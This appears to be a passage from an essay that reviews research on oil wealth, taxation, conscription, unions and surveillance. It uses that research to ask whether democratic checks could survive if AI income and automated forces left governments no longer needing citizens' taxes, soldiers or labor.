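In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross also found that democracies with more oil income were more likely to fail, and Lall's corrections hardly changed the result. The effect was clear only after 1980. For that period, Lall's figures imply that each doubling of oil income per person raises the odds of breakdown by about 18%. Doubling overall income per person roughly halves those odds, so a democracy that oil made much richer could still be safer than before.

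Ross found a statistically significant effect of oil in countries with incomes below $5,000 per person but not in richer ones. The estimated effect is slightly larger in the richer group, at 0.129 compared with 0.113, but it is much less certain and so falls short of significance, probably because so few rich democracies have broken down. These figures therefore don't show that prosperity protects democracies from the effect of oil, though it may protect them for other reasons.

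Ross argues that oil endangers democracy because it helps whoever is in office. An elected leader can use the money to cut taxes and increase public spending, and the resulting popularity makes it easier to dismantle limits on the leader's power. If he is right, checks on the government would weaken early, while elections continued.

### Damage short of a breakdown

The yes-or-no measure of democracy that Wiens and colleagues use can miss this kind of damage, because a country may go on holding elections, and count as a democracy, long after its legislature has stopped controlling the president. They therefore repeated their analysis with a rating of executive constraints, meaning how far other institutions limit a country's leader. They report similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but few democracies depend on oil, so both analyses have few such cases to draw on.

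Local governments provide many more cases. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) studied about 950 municipalities in Brazil. Since 1997, Brazilian law has shared out royalties from offshore oil by a formula based on each municipality's location and population. Mayors can't influence either factor or the world oil price, and the wells are too far out at sea to affect most local economies in other ways. The money is therefore close to a random windfall, which makes it much easier to separate its effects from those of a town's history or wealth.

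More oil money made incumbents more likely to win reelection, particularly where local institutions were weak. In those places, incumbents hired more public employees, spent more on administration and on their campaigns, and got more people to vote. Bhavnani and colleagues interpret this as clientelism, in which politicians trade jobs and favors for votes. They argue that strong courts, councils and auditors would make such politicians more likely to get caught.

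These findings support the optimists' view that institutions matter, but they also show how oil money can weaken a check without anyone canceling an election. Voters could still remove their mayors, but the mayors had more ways to win them over. The mayors did not control Brazil's national government, courts or police. A national leader with a similar windfall might be able to weaken those as well.

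Oil wealth may do some harm even where institutions are strong. *Can Oil Windfalls Decrease Fiscal Accountability?* (2025) looks at American states without term limits between 1963 and 2007. Politicians normally have more reason to manage money carefully when they can run again than when they are in their final term. But in these states, oil windfalls led to higher taxes and spending and slower growth, much as final terms do elsewhere. The prospect of re-election seems to have restrained politicians less once the oil money arrived.

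However, the study found this only when a Democrat was in office. If windfalls generally weakened voters' control, the effect should appear under both parties. The tax increase is also the opposite of what rentier state theories predict. The evidence better supports a change in how some politicians spend money than a general decline in democratic checks, and all of these states kept holding competitive elections.

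### Norway and Timor-Leste

Norway is the standard example of a democracy that found oil and remained a democracy. It had competitive elections, a capable civil service and a fairly rich economy before its first major discoveries in the late 1960s. Bhavnani and colleagues describe the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl's argument that these institutions helped Norway correct policy mistakes and limit the scramble for oil money. Because the government was already well funded, it also "felt no strong need for a qualitatively new revenue base".

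But Norway had all of these advantages, so its example can't show which of them mattered. It is also a case of only moderate dependence on oil, since most of the government's revenue still comes from elsewhere, much of it from taxes on Norwegians' work and spending.

Timor-Leste, a poor country in Southeast Asia, is a much harder test. According to Schmoll and Swenson, oil averaged 40% of its GDP from 2001, and withdrawals from its petroleum fund paid for 85% of government spending between 2008 and 2022. It also had almost none of Norway's advantages. Portugal had neglected it for centuries, and Indonesia then occupied it brutally from 1975 to 1999. When it became independent in 2002, many of its state institutions didn't yet exist.

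Rival parties in Timor-Leste handed over power peacefully after elections in 2007, 2017, 2018 and 2023, even though the state relied on oil money more than taxes. This suggests that needing taxpayers is not the only reason rulers accept elections. In 2015 the two largest parties formed a coalition that could have shared the oil money and shut out everyone else, but by 2017 they were competing against each other again.

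Democracy has survived in Timor-Leste without careful management of the oil money. A 2005 law set a yearly limit on withdrawals from the petroleum fund but let parliament approve more, and governments have exceeded the limit in every year but one since 2009. They have spent heavily on public jobs, construction contracts and payments to veterans of the independence struggle. The veterans' payments alone have cost more than the entire health budget since at least 2010. Patronage of this kind is supposed to destroy democracy, but voters have continued to remove governments.

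Schmoll and Swenson credit the parties' commitment to democracy, their popularity from the independence struggle, support from abroad, and the absence of any party strong enough to dominate. Explaining a democracy by its leaders' belief in democracy risks circular reasoning, since the main sign of that belief may be that they left office when they lost. Here, though, there is earlier evidence, because the resistance movement pledged in 1998 to create a multiparty state. The balance between the parties may have mattered just as much, since each could expect to win again.

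Timor-Leste has been a democracy even though its government has had very little financial need for taxpayers, so a government's source of revenue doesn't by itself determine whether a country is democratic. But Timor-Leste is one small country, and its democracy was only 21 years old when Schmoll and Swenson's study ended. Its government still relied on human soldiers and police, and security spending stayed at around 5% to 6% of the budget.

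### Guyana and Venezuela

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, is going through one of the largest oil booms in history relative to its size. ExxonMobil found oil offshore in 2015, and production began in December 2019. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) reports that oil already supplies over 37% of government revenue and that the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

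Guyana's democracy came close to failing during the same period. In December 2018 the government lost a no-confidence motion by one vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it for more than a year. The opposition narrowly won the election in March 2020, and people aligned with the government tried to alter the results in the country's largest district. President David Granger gave up power only after five months of pressure.

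Swenson and Schmoll argue that oil was not the main cause. Guyana's two big parties draw most of their support from different ethnic groups, and the list of candidates with the most votes takes the presidency, even without a majority. The losers are largely shut out of power, and neither party trusts the other to give it a fair chance next time. Granger's party had rigged elections decades earlier, and the rival party's president suspended parliament in 2014 to avoid a vote of no confidence, months before ExxonMobil announced its discovery.

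Given this history, Guyana would probably have had a crisis even without oil. Oil could still have made the crisis worse, because politicians on both sides knew that the winner would control an enormous new income. Most of the people Swenson and Schmoll interviewed thought that oil might have added to the temptation to stay in power but did not cause the crisis.

Swenson and Schmoll also find no sign that the government is using oil money to buy loyalty or repress its opponents. Police spending has grown more slowly than the budget, and public employment rose only from 22% of the workforce in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021. But the employment figures end little more than a year after production began, so they don't cover any later effects of the money. The government has since loosened the rules of its oil fund, raised the limits on withdrawals and handed out cash grants. It won reelection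 in September 2025 with a larger majority, which could reflect patronage, genuine satisfaction or both.

Outsiders did a great deal to save Guyana's democracy. The Caribbean Court of Justice, the country's highest court of appeal, ruled against the government, and the United States imposed travel bans on people it held responsible for undermining the election. Foreign governments would be far less able to rescue democracy in a country that led the world in AI.

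Venezuela's democracy lasted much longer under oil but eventually broke down. In their 2007 draft, Haber and Menaldo proposed neighboring Colombia as a guide to how Venezuela might have developed without oil. The two had been one country until 1830, and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. Both moved to elected civilian government in the late 1950s, so oil did not keep Venezuela from becoming a democracy. But Venezuela has since become a dictatorship, while Colombia has kept competitive elections despite decades of civil war. This later divergence makes the comparison less favorable to Haber and Menaldo's view that oil makes no difference, though two countries can't settle the matter.

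Caselli and Tesei note that Venezuela's swings between democracy and autocracy closely follow the price of oil. The order of events suggests that low and high prices both did harm. Democracy survived the boom of the 1970s and the nationalization of the oil industry in 1976. When prices fell in the 1980s, the main parties could no longer pay for the benefits voters had come to expect, and riots and two failed coups followed. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, when oil was near its lowest price in decades. Prices then rose sharply, and Chávez could spend heavily on supporters while weakening the courts and legislature. In 2004, the governing majority expanded the Supreme Court from 20 seats to 32.

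In December 2002, managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a national strike to force Chávez from office, and oil production collapsed. Few workers have had such direct control over a government's income. But Chávez kept the support of most of the army, held out for two months, fired about 18,000 of the company's employees and gradually restored production without them.

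## Whether being taxed makes citizens hold governments to account

Oil money can weaken democratic checks by paying for patronage or police, so the history of oil states can't show how much of the damage comes from the absence of taxes. For the fiscal contract to work, people have to demand more from a government that taxes them, and the government has to meet some of those demands to get its money. Researchers have tested whether taxation makes people more demanding by running field and laboratory experiments in which some people are taxed and others are not. There is much less evidence on whether governments give way.

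### A tax campaign in Kananga

In 2016, the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tried to tax most of the city's residents for the first time. In randomly chosen neighborhoods, collectors went door to door to register property owners and ask them for property tax. In the other neighborhoods, owners still had to go to the tax ministry to pay. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) compared 356 neighborhoods and found that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

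Weigel then measured how many residents came to a town hall meeting with officials or handed in a written evaluation of the provincial government. In the untaxed neighborhoods, 16% did at least one of these. The campaign raised this share by 5 percentage points, or 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. The effect did not appear to fade between four and thirteen months after the collectors' visits.

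In the taxed neighborhoods, 86% of the people who took part had not paid the tax, and registered residents who paid were no more likely to participate than those who didn't. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because people who haven't yet paid can still refuse. About a third of comments at the meetings explicitly asked for better government in return for taxes. But bargaining can't explain why people who had already paid also came. Weigel suggests that the campaign also convinced some residents that the government was becoming more capable, and so more worth influencing.

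Even after the campaign, property tax supplied just under 5% of the province's revenue, so the government could have managed without it. Residents still made demands, which suggests that receiving a tax bill can prompt people to do so even when the government doesn't depend on the payment.

The effect may not be the same in a rich democracy. Most residents had never been formally taxed before, and according to a post from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), the study can't show whether the effect wears off as people get used to paying. Taxed residents reported less contact with their local chiefs and no greater interest in national politics, so some of the new participation may have replaced older kinds. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was also not a democracy, so the experiment is better evidence about how demands for representation begin than about whether established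 checks survive.

### Why people might care more about taxes than about oil money

Besides bargaining, loss aversion might make people more demanding when they are taxed. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) starts from the finding that people usually mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. If they think of their earnings before tax as theirs, wasted taxes are a loss to them, while wasted oil money is only a gain they missed.

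Suppose one government collects 20 per citizen in tax and another receives 20 per citizen from oil. Each spends 12 on services and wastes 8. Compared with having no government, the oil state's citizen is 12 better off and the taxpayer is 8 worse off. Without the waste, the oil state's citizen would be 20 better off and the taxpayer would break even. If people feel losses twice as strongly as equal gains, the waste lowers the oil state citizen's satisfaction by 8 and the taxpayer's by 16. If protesting would lower either citizen's satisfaction by 10, only the taxpayer would protest.

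Martin tested this in Kampala, Uganda, with 296 people playing citizens in a game. In one version, a citizen received 1,000 shillings, about 40 cents, and lost half of it to a tax. The organizers doubled the tax and gave the 1,000 shillings to a leader to divide between the two players. In the other version, the citizen received 500 shillings, and the leader's 1,000 came from the organizers. Citizens could then pay 100 shillings to take 400 away from a leader they thought had kept too much.

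Both versions left the players with the same amounts, but taxed citizens punished leaders who returned less than about 460 shillings on average, compared with 408 when there was no tax, a difference of about 13%. The difference was about 30% among the groups with the most experience of paying taxes. Citizens couldn't refuse the tax and met each leader only once, so they had nothing to gain from bargaining.

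The game made the loss unusually obvious because citizens held the money before it was taxed. Workers whose employers deduct income tax may think of their take-home pay as what they earn. Taxes included in prices are even easier to overlook. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found across countries that taxation was associated with greater accountability mainly when the taxes were direct, such as income taxes. In their experiments in Uganda, people had little sense that the budget belonged to them when it was funded by hidden indirect taxes.

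### When the source of the money makes little difference

In *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, Paler (2012) studied 1,863 adults in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. One group received 10,000 rupiah, about $1, and learned that most of the district's money came from the central government and natural resources. The other group learned that taxes supplied a substantial part of the budget. It received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax, so both groups kept the same amount.

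Among those who paid the pretend tax, 81% wanted to learn more about how the government spent its budget, compared with 76% of the others. Everyone could also return a postcard telling the government that they were satisfied or that it should do better. The tax didn't make people more likely to send one, but it raised critical responses by about 6 percentage points. Loomas and colleagues later used the original data and code to check the published version, Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), and reproduced seven of its eight claims.

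Paler also told half of each group how the government had spent its money. Only about 30% had gone on direct programs and services for citizens, less than most people expected. Learning this raised interest in the budget from 73% to 79% among people who had paid no tax, and from 77% to 85% among those who had. People who were told where the oil money went were therefore slightly more interested than people who had paid tax but weren't told how it was spent. Publishing a government's accounts might make up for much of the scrutiny lost when it stops taxing people, at least while someone independent can check them.

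*Taxation without Representation?* (2017), by de la Cuesta, Milner, Nielson and Knack, gave large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda the chance to sign petitions and donate money to support scrutiny of government spending. About half did so, and people were no more likely to do it when the money came from taxes than when it came from oil or foreign aid. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests that this is because value-added taxes hide what people pay, and because many people feel they own all public money wherever it comes from.

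| Where | Measure of citizens' demands | No tax, or money from other sources | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kananga (Weigel) | Attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation | 16% | 21% |
| Blora (Paler) | Wanted to learn more about the budget | 76% | 81% |
| Kampala (Martin) | Share a leader had to return to avoid punishment | 41% | 46% |
| Ghana and Uganda (*Taxation without Representation?*) | Signed a petition or donated money | About half | About half |

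On these figures, taxes account for about a quarter of the participation in Kananga's taxed neighborhoods, much less of the pressure in Blora and Kampala, and none in Ghana and Uganda. This could understate their importance, because the people in the comparison groups also lived in countries with taxes. In Blora, 93% of participants' households had paid at least one tax in the previous year. An experiment that adds a small tax for an afternoon can't show how a society would change if most people stopped paying tax for a generation.

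### Do governments give way?

Weigel could not test whether Kananga's government improved in response, because it provides most services to areas larger than a single neighborhood. He cites studies from Latin America that found local governments were less corrupt and spent more on public services when taxes made up more of their revenue. These studies fit the fiscal contract, though they don't show that citizens' demands caused the improvement.

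Martin describes a clear case from the Ugandan town of Lira in 2012. Market vendors, who paid fees to the town, dumped rotting garbage outside City Hall after the council stopped collecting it, and collection soon resumed. That same year, investigators found that almost $20 million in foreign aid had disappeared from the prime minister's office, and Martin found no reports of protests about it. But the garbage itself may explain this difference as much as the fees do, because the vendors could see and smell it and it was driving away their customers.

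Governments can also respond to angry taxpayers by taxing them less. Uganda used to collect a graduated tax from adult men and could jail those who didn't pay. It abolished the tax in 2006, after the opposition began to campaign against it. Martin suggests that governments that do this give up revenue in exchange for fewer demands from citizens. A government could also move to taxes that people don't notice. Weigel thinks this may be why many undemocratic governments in poor countries make so little use of property and income taxes.

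AI income would make this exchange much cheaper for a government. In a democracy, it might happen without bad intentions. A party that promised to abolish income tax because AI companies could pay for everything would probably be popular, and voters who supported it would be giving up some of their leverage.

### Evidence from comparisons between countries

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, considered whether governments become more democratic when taxes are high or when taxes are high relative to the public services people get for them. He found support for the second idea, so people seem to care about how much they pay for a given amount of services.

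If a government collects 20 in tax and spends 20 on services, each unit of services costs taxpayers 1. Suppose AI income then lets it spend 40 without changing the tax. The price falls to 0.5, and Ross's theory predicts less pressure on the government. If the tax still raised 20 but spending on services fell to 10, the price would rise to 2 and the theory predicts more pressure. This may help explain why people in Kananga reacted so strongly to a small tax from a government that had given them very little. It also suggests that a token tax would do little to preserve accountability in a country where AI income paid for generous services.

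Better data have since made it easier to separate tax revenue from natural resource revenue. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) used a new international dataset and found that governments relying more on resource revenue tended to be less democratic. This finding supports the resource curse hypothesis, but it can't by itself show that the lack of taxes is responsible.

Governments with resource income do not usually give up taxes altogether. *Is there a fiscal resource curse?* (Masi, Savoia and Sen, 2024) cites an estimate by James that an extra dollar of resource revenue led American states to collect only 25 cents less from other sources. In the paper's own analysis of 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015, those with more income from oil and other resources concentrated in a small area tended to be less able to collect taxes. This pattern disappeared where other institutions effectively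 limited the head of government's power.

Masi and colleagues argue that a strong parliament can audit the budget and warn against neglecting the tax system, and that limits on a leader's discretion make patronage harder. If so, taxation may not only help preserve democratic checks but also be preserved by them. A country that already had a strong legislature might keep taxing its people after AI income arrived, and keep the administrative ability to raise taxes again if that income fell. But a working tax system does not guarantee taxpayers influence, particularly if the government could close the legislature and still collect taxes.

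### Did consent begin with rulers' weakness?

The history of parliaments gives further reason to doubt that rulers' need for taxes is enough to produce representation. Boucoyannis traced England's Parliament to the Crown's strength, and *Kings as Judges* (2021) extends the argument to the rest of Europe. Parliaments became lasting institutions in places where rulers could compel the powerful to attend, and they dealt with justice as well as taxes.

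If this is right, a state strengthened by AI would not necessarily become less accountable, as long as it taxed the owners of AI companies. However, medieval kings could compel their nobles but still needed them. Nobles had land, armed followers and local authority, and could sometimes defeat a king by joining forces against him. A government with its own AI systems and automated forces might be able to compel everyone without needing any of them, and medieval history has no example of that.

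David Stasavage's *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) puts more weight on rulers' weakness. In this account, early rulers sought consent partly because they didn't know what people produced and lacked the officials to find out and collect a share. A ruler who couldn't estimate a village's harvest did better to negotiate with its council. Rulers with an effective bureaucracy, as in imperial China, had less reason to seek their subjects' consent.

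AI could supply both the information and the bureaucracy, so the fiscal contract could fail while most people still had jobs and paid tax.

But rich democracies have already gone a long way in this direction, with employers reporting wages to the tax authorities, and they still hold elections. Stasavage argues that the order of events matters, because a society with established habits of consent can build a strong bureaucracy without losing them. These democracies are some of the best evidence that democratic checks can outlast one of their original causes. But they only partly test what AI might do, because the people who ran their bureaucracies could still refuse orders, and their governments still needed taxpayers to work.

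### Defending money they didn't pay in

People don't seem to need to pay tax to regard public money as theirs. In *Owning It* (2022), de la Cuesta, Martin, Milner and Nielson report experiments in Ghana and Uganda, including one with a nationally representative sample of Ugandans. People who felt more ownership of public revenue put more pressure on their leaders. Simple interventions could strengthen people's sense of ownership over oil and aid money until they demanded as much accountability for it as for taxes. Citizens who came to see AI income as common property, perhaps because they received a share of it, might therefore watch it as closely as taxpayers watch tax revenue.

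Citizens who believed that an AI company's taxes belonged to them would have less power to back up their demands, however, because they could not withhold taxes that the company paid. Residents of Kananga who asked why they should pay for a government that did nothing for them could refuse to pay.

Citizens who no longer paid tax could still go to court, protest or vote out the government, as voters in oil-funded Timor-Leste have done. The experiments suggest that no longer being taxed would only moderately reduce people's willingness to hold a government to account. Losing the ability to refuse payment would be more serious, since that ability matters most when a government has begun to ignore election results and court rulings.

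## What happened when states needed fewer soldiers and workers

Citizens can refuse to fight or work, as well as refuse to pay taxes. Governments' need for soldiers and for particular groups of workers has risen and fallen since 1800, often because of new technology, so some people have gained these kinds of leverage and others have lost them.

### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

For most of history, an army of millions would have starved because soldiers had to live largely off the land they marched through. Railways could carry enough food and ammunition to supply an army that size. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful.

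Great powers' wartime forces averaged about 480,000 people in the nineteenth century and nearly 2.8 million in the twentieth. In the working-paper version, Onorato and colleagues estimated that wartime forces grew by about 2 million after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. The share of the population in uniform rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 1.6% in the eighteenth century. After 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical, the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Great powers have fought few wars since then, so the estimate of the fall is less certain.

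The growth of the railways raised the demand for soldiers for reasons largely separate from domestic politics, since governments that expected war did not generally build more track, though they often nationalized the railways they had. This matters because a link between large armies and voting rights would prove little if governments had built mass armies only where they already trusted their people.

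### Whether soldiers got the vote

Conscripts can lose a war by fighting half-heartedly, so a ruler has to give them a reason to fight well. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue that soldiers will believe a promise of money only if the ruler is likely to need them again. Their argument is much like Acemoglu and Robinson's about revolt.

Suppose payments to veterans cost a country's elite 3 units a year. If the elite stops paying, the soldiers won't fight in the next war, and defeat will cost the elite 50. When the chance of war is 10% a year, stopping the payments saves 3 but costs 5 on average, so the elite keeps paying. When the chance falls to 2%, stopping costs only 1 on average, so the elite stops. Soldiers who expect a long peace will therefore want the vote instead of a promise of payments.

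Ticchi and Vindigni point out that many European countries introduced universal suffrage during or soon after a world war, including Denmark and Norway in 1915, Sweden in 1918, the Netherlands in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. But Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War, so these dates are weak evidence that governments gave people the vote in return for fighting.

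Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, carried out a better test. They looked at 1,371 cases, each covering one country in one year, in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended it to more social classes in 47 of them. Ingesson and colleagues then estimated the chance of an extension in a given year:

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
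| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

At these rates, a country that fought for five years with conscripts would have about a 47% chance of extending the vote, compared with 7% for one that fought without them. Conscription had no similar link with reforms that gave only women the vote, which fits the explanation, since governments almost never conscripted women. With only 47 extensions, though, a few wars could strongly influence the result.

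Conscription did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, even just after a war, when large numbers of trained soldiers were coming home. This counts against the idea that rulers accepted democracy because they feared an armed revolt. It fits better with the idea that governments gave men the vote in return for their accepting being sent to fight.

### After the draft ended

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France, Spain, Italy and Germany ended or suspended it between 2001 and 2011. All six still hold competitive elections, and none has taken the vote away from the men it stopped drafting. If democracy depended on mass armies, it should have weakened in these countries when their governments stopped needing them.

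The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting men for Vietnam who were too young to vote. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote, a small but clear example of a right outlasting the leverage that helped win it.

Governments may be more willing to end conscription when their countries are already safe and stable, so these cases may make ending it look safer than it is. But Ingesson and colleagues also found no link between conscription and the survival of democracy in a much larger set of countries, though democratic breakdowns are rare and the study could have missed a modest effect. Conscription did not reliably prevent coups either. Conscripts helped carry out the 1973 coup in Chile, and Argentina had several coups while it had a conscript army. In the early 1960s, French conscripts helped defeat a coup attempt against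 Charles de Gaulle by refusing to obey their officers. Ingesson and colleagues consider this an exception, because soldiers in a well-run army find it hard to organize a refusal.

Ending the draft also took away less of citizens' leverage than it might seem. Margulies (2024) notes in *Drafting restraint* that fewer than 20% of the more than 11 million draft-age Americans who served in the Vietnam era were drafted, and that over 57% of eligible men legally avoided service. Volunteers are still citizens who can refuse orders, and a government has to pay them enough to enlist, mostly from taxes on other people's work. So democracy's survival in these countries without a mass army doesn't show that it could survive if machines replaced the soldiers.

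### Taxes on the rich

The end of mass armies may have changed what voters could get from elections. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) collects top income tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview with Scheve, no country's income tax on high earners exceeded 10% before 1914. Top rates then passed 70% in some of the countries that raised mass armies for the First World War.

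Across the whole period, Scheve and Stasavage found that mass mobilization raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote had no clear effect. They report the same pattern for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*.

In Britain, taxes took 8% of a £10,000 income in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918, while their share of a £100 income rose from 5.4% to 9.9%. In Canada, the finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, and its opponents complained that it was conscripting lives but not wealth. The government introduced an income tax in July.

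Votes and military service seem to have done most to raise taxes on the rich when citizens had both. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's models, mobilization raised top tax rates by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by only 1 point elsewhere. A second model shows a smaller gap that could be due to chance. These results give some support to the pessimists' claim that elections can continue while ordinary voters get less from them.

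But Scheve and Stasavage attribute the tax increases to beliefs about fairness rather than to bargaining power. When the state asked poorer men to risk their lives, people could more easily argue that the rich should sacrifice something too. That argument lost its force after the mass wars ended. In the interview, Scheve says only a minority of Americans surveyed wanted a tax system radically more progressive than the one they had. If so, lower top rates may reflect what voters want.

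The wartime tax increases were also uneven. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) finds that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* presents evidence that countries whose factories and other capital were badly damaged in war raised these taxes much less, because they needed to rebuild. On Dorr and Shin's account, a wealthy enough elite could block these taxes even when the state needed millions of soldiers, which is a bad sign for a country where a few people own most of the AI.

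### Wars that cost voters little

Voters who have to fight and pay for a war have strong reasons to question it. In *Democratic Militarism*, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that voters become more willing to support war when expensive equipment replaces soldiers and wealthier people pay most of the cost.

Suppose a country has 100 citizens, and a war would cost 1,000 in total but bring each citizen benefits worth 6, or 600 in total. If everyone shares the cost equally, each person pays 10 and has a reason to oppose the war. If the richest 20 people pay 80% of the cost, the other 80 pay only 2.5 each. Each of those 80 gains 3.5, and together they can outvote the rich, even though the war makes the country poorer.

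In this account, voters still control the government but have little reason to restrain it. In a September 2011 poll that Caverley cites, half of Americans said the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made very little difference to their lives. Democracies accounted for under 15% of participation in new military interventions between 1960 and 1989, and 43% between 2000 and 2009. The number of democracies also grew, so the increase doesn't show that individual democracies became more aggressive.

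Caverley's survey research is more direct evidence. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism* finds that people's relative wealth predicts their support for defense spending in several democracies. In Israel, relative income also helped predict willingness to use force. But in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist David Lake objects that the theory relies on a model in which the middle-income voter decides how much to tax the rich. That model has done poorly in studies of other policies, partly because the rich have other ways to influence governments.

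Margulies's results also count against the idea that a draft restrains leaders. In surveys, people are less willing to support a war if conscripts will fight it. Yet in data on 177 states from 1816 to 2011, countries with conscription were no less likely to start conflicts. Either leaders pay little attention to this part of public opinion, or too few people expect to be drafted.

Borrowing to pay for wars may also weaken scrutiny. *One Reason We Have Endless War* (Kreps, 2018), an extract from the book *Taxing Wars*, contrasts the First World War, when special taxes covered about a third of American costs, with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which the government financed entirely by borrowing. Some members of Congress proposed war taxes in 2007 and 2009, but the proposals failed. Kreps argues that leaders borrow because they know voters would object to a tax, and that borrowing has helped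 make wars longer and more expensive.

Experiments support part of this argument. In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) asked people in the United States and Britain about wars financed in different ways. The Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* reports that support was around 15% lower when taxes paid for the war. A government with a large income from AI could pay for a war without taxing or borrowing, and using machines instead of soldiers could prevent most of its casualties.

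Voters did eventually punish politicians over Iraq. In Tankel's *Book Review Roundtable* on *Taxing Wars*, the foreign-policy researcher Anthony Dworkin cites an analysis that found the war was the most important single factor in Barack Obama's 2008 victory. Elections still worked as a check on war, but the 2008 election came more than five years after the invasion.

### Coal miners, oil workers and unions

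Some workers have much more leverage than others because of where they work. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped make mass democracy possible because miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop an industrial economy by striking together. Large numbers of miners dug the coal underground, where managers could not easily supervise them, and it then passed along a few railway lines and through a few ports. Oil needs fewer workers. Pumps and pipelines move much of it, and tankers can change course to avoid a strike.

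British miners lost their leverage over the government within about a decade. Their strike in early 1974 helped bring down Edward Heath's government, which had put much of industry on a three-day week to save electricity. When they struck again in 1984, the government had built up large coal stocks, and power stations burned more oil. The miners gave up after a year. Britain remained a democracy, but the miners could no longer force an election.

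Oil workers have sometimes had great leverage too. Strikes in late 1978 halted Iran's oil exports and helped overthrow the Shah, though democracy did not follow. Venezuela's oil strike of 2002 and 2003 failed, which shows that leverage also depends on whether a government can hold out and replace the strikers.

Broader comparisons suggest that industrial workers played an important part in winning democracy. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), the sociologist Adaner Usmani measured workers' capacity for disruption by employment in industries such as manufacturing, mining and transport. Countries where this capacity was greater tended to be more democratic. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig studied opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. They found a very robust link between movements dominated by industrial workers and a later change to democracy,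 but mixed evidence for middle-class movements.

In an article for a wider audience, Dahlum and colleagues add that democracy followed industrial workers' campaigns much more often than it followed periods without mass protest. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. This may be because peasants lacked the power to change the government, or because they didn't particularly want democracy. If they failed for lack of power, people left without jobs by AI might fail for the same reason, however much they wanted democracy.

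These studies are mostly about how countries become democratic. The decline of unions is a better test of whether democracy survives when workers lose organized power. Across the OECD, the average share of employees in a union fell from about 30% in 1985 to 16% in 2018. In the United States it fell from 20.1% in 1983 to 9.9% in 2024. Most of these countries remained democracies. Estonia has one of the lowest rates in the OECD, at around 6%, and is still a stable democracy.

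But employers can need workers just as much when unions are weaker. Someone who leaves a union can still resign, and a government still loses tax revenue if millions of people stop working. Union decline shows what happens when workers find it harder to act together, while AI could make it matter much less whether they do. Governments and employers also helped to weaken unions, so the decline was partly a result of political change as well as a possible cause.

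### Surveillance and protest

People can still protest when the state doesn't need their labor, but Beraja and colleagues' research in China suggests that facial recognition makes this harder. People are more likely to protest in good weather, so the researchers used the weather to separate the technology's effect from other differences between places. Where the police had bought more facial recognition, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

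In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. These purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. The timing doesn't show that surveillance caused the decline, because a government already attacking its opponents has more reason to buy the technology. But the pattern suggests that the danger extends to countries with elections.

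Surveillance has not made protest impossible. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, despite some of the most extensive surveillance in the world. The government dropped most restrictions within weeks, though police later tracked down and detained some protesters. The spread of the virus and the economic damage from lockdowns also pushed the government to change course, so it is unclear how much the protests achieved.

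### Losing every kind of leverage at once

Citizens of an established democracy have never lost their leverage as taxpayers, soldiers and workers all at once. When Britain and the United States ended conscription, they still depended on taxing work, and strikes could still do serious damage. When unions declined, governments still needed people to staff their armies and pay taxes. Timor-Leste's government hardly needed taxpayers, but it needed soldiers and police.

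A democracy that survives the loss of one kind of citizen leverage may not survive the loss of all of them. Suppose tax, military and labor leverage each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a ruler who tries to abolish elections. Citizens with all three have an 87.5% chance of stopping the ruler. Their chance falls to 75% with two, 50% with one and zero with none, unless courts, rival elites or something else can stop the ruler. Anyone who studied only countries that had lost one kind of leverage would probably conclude that none of the three mattered much.

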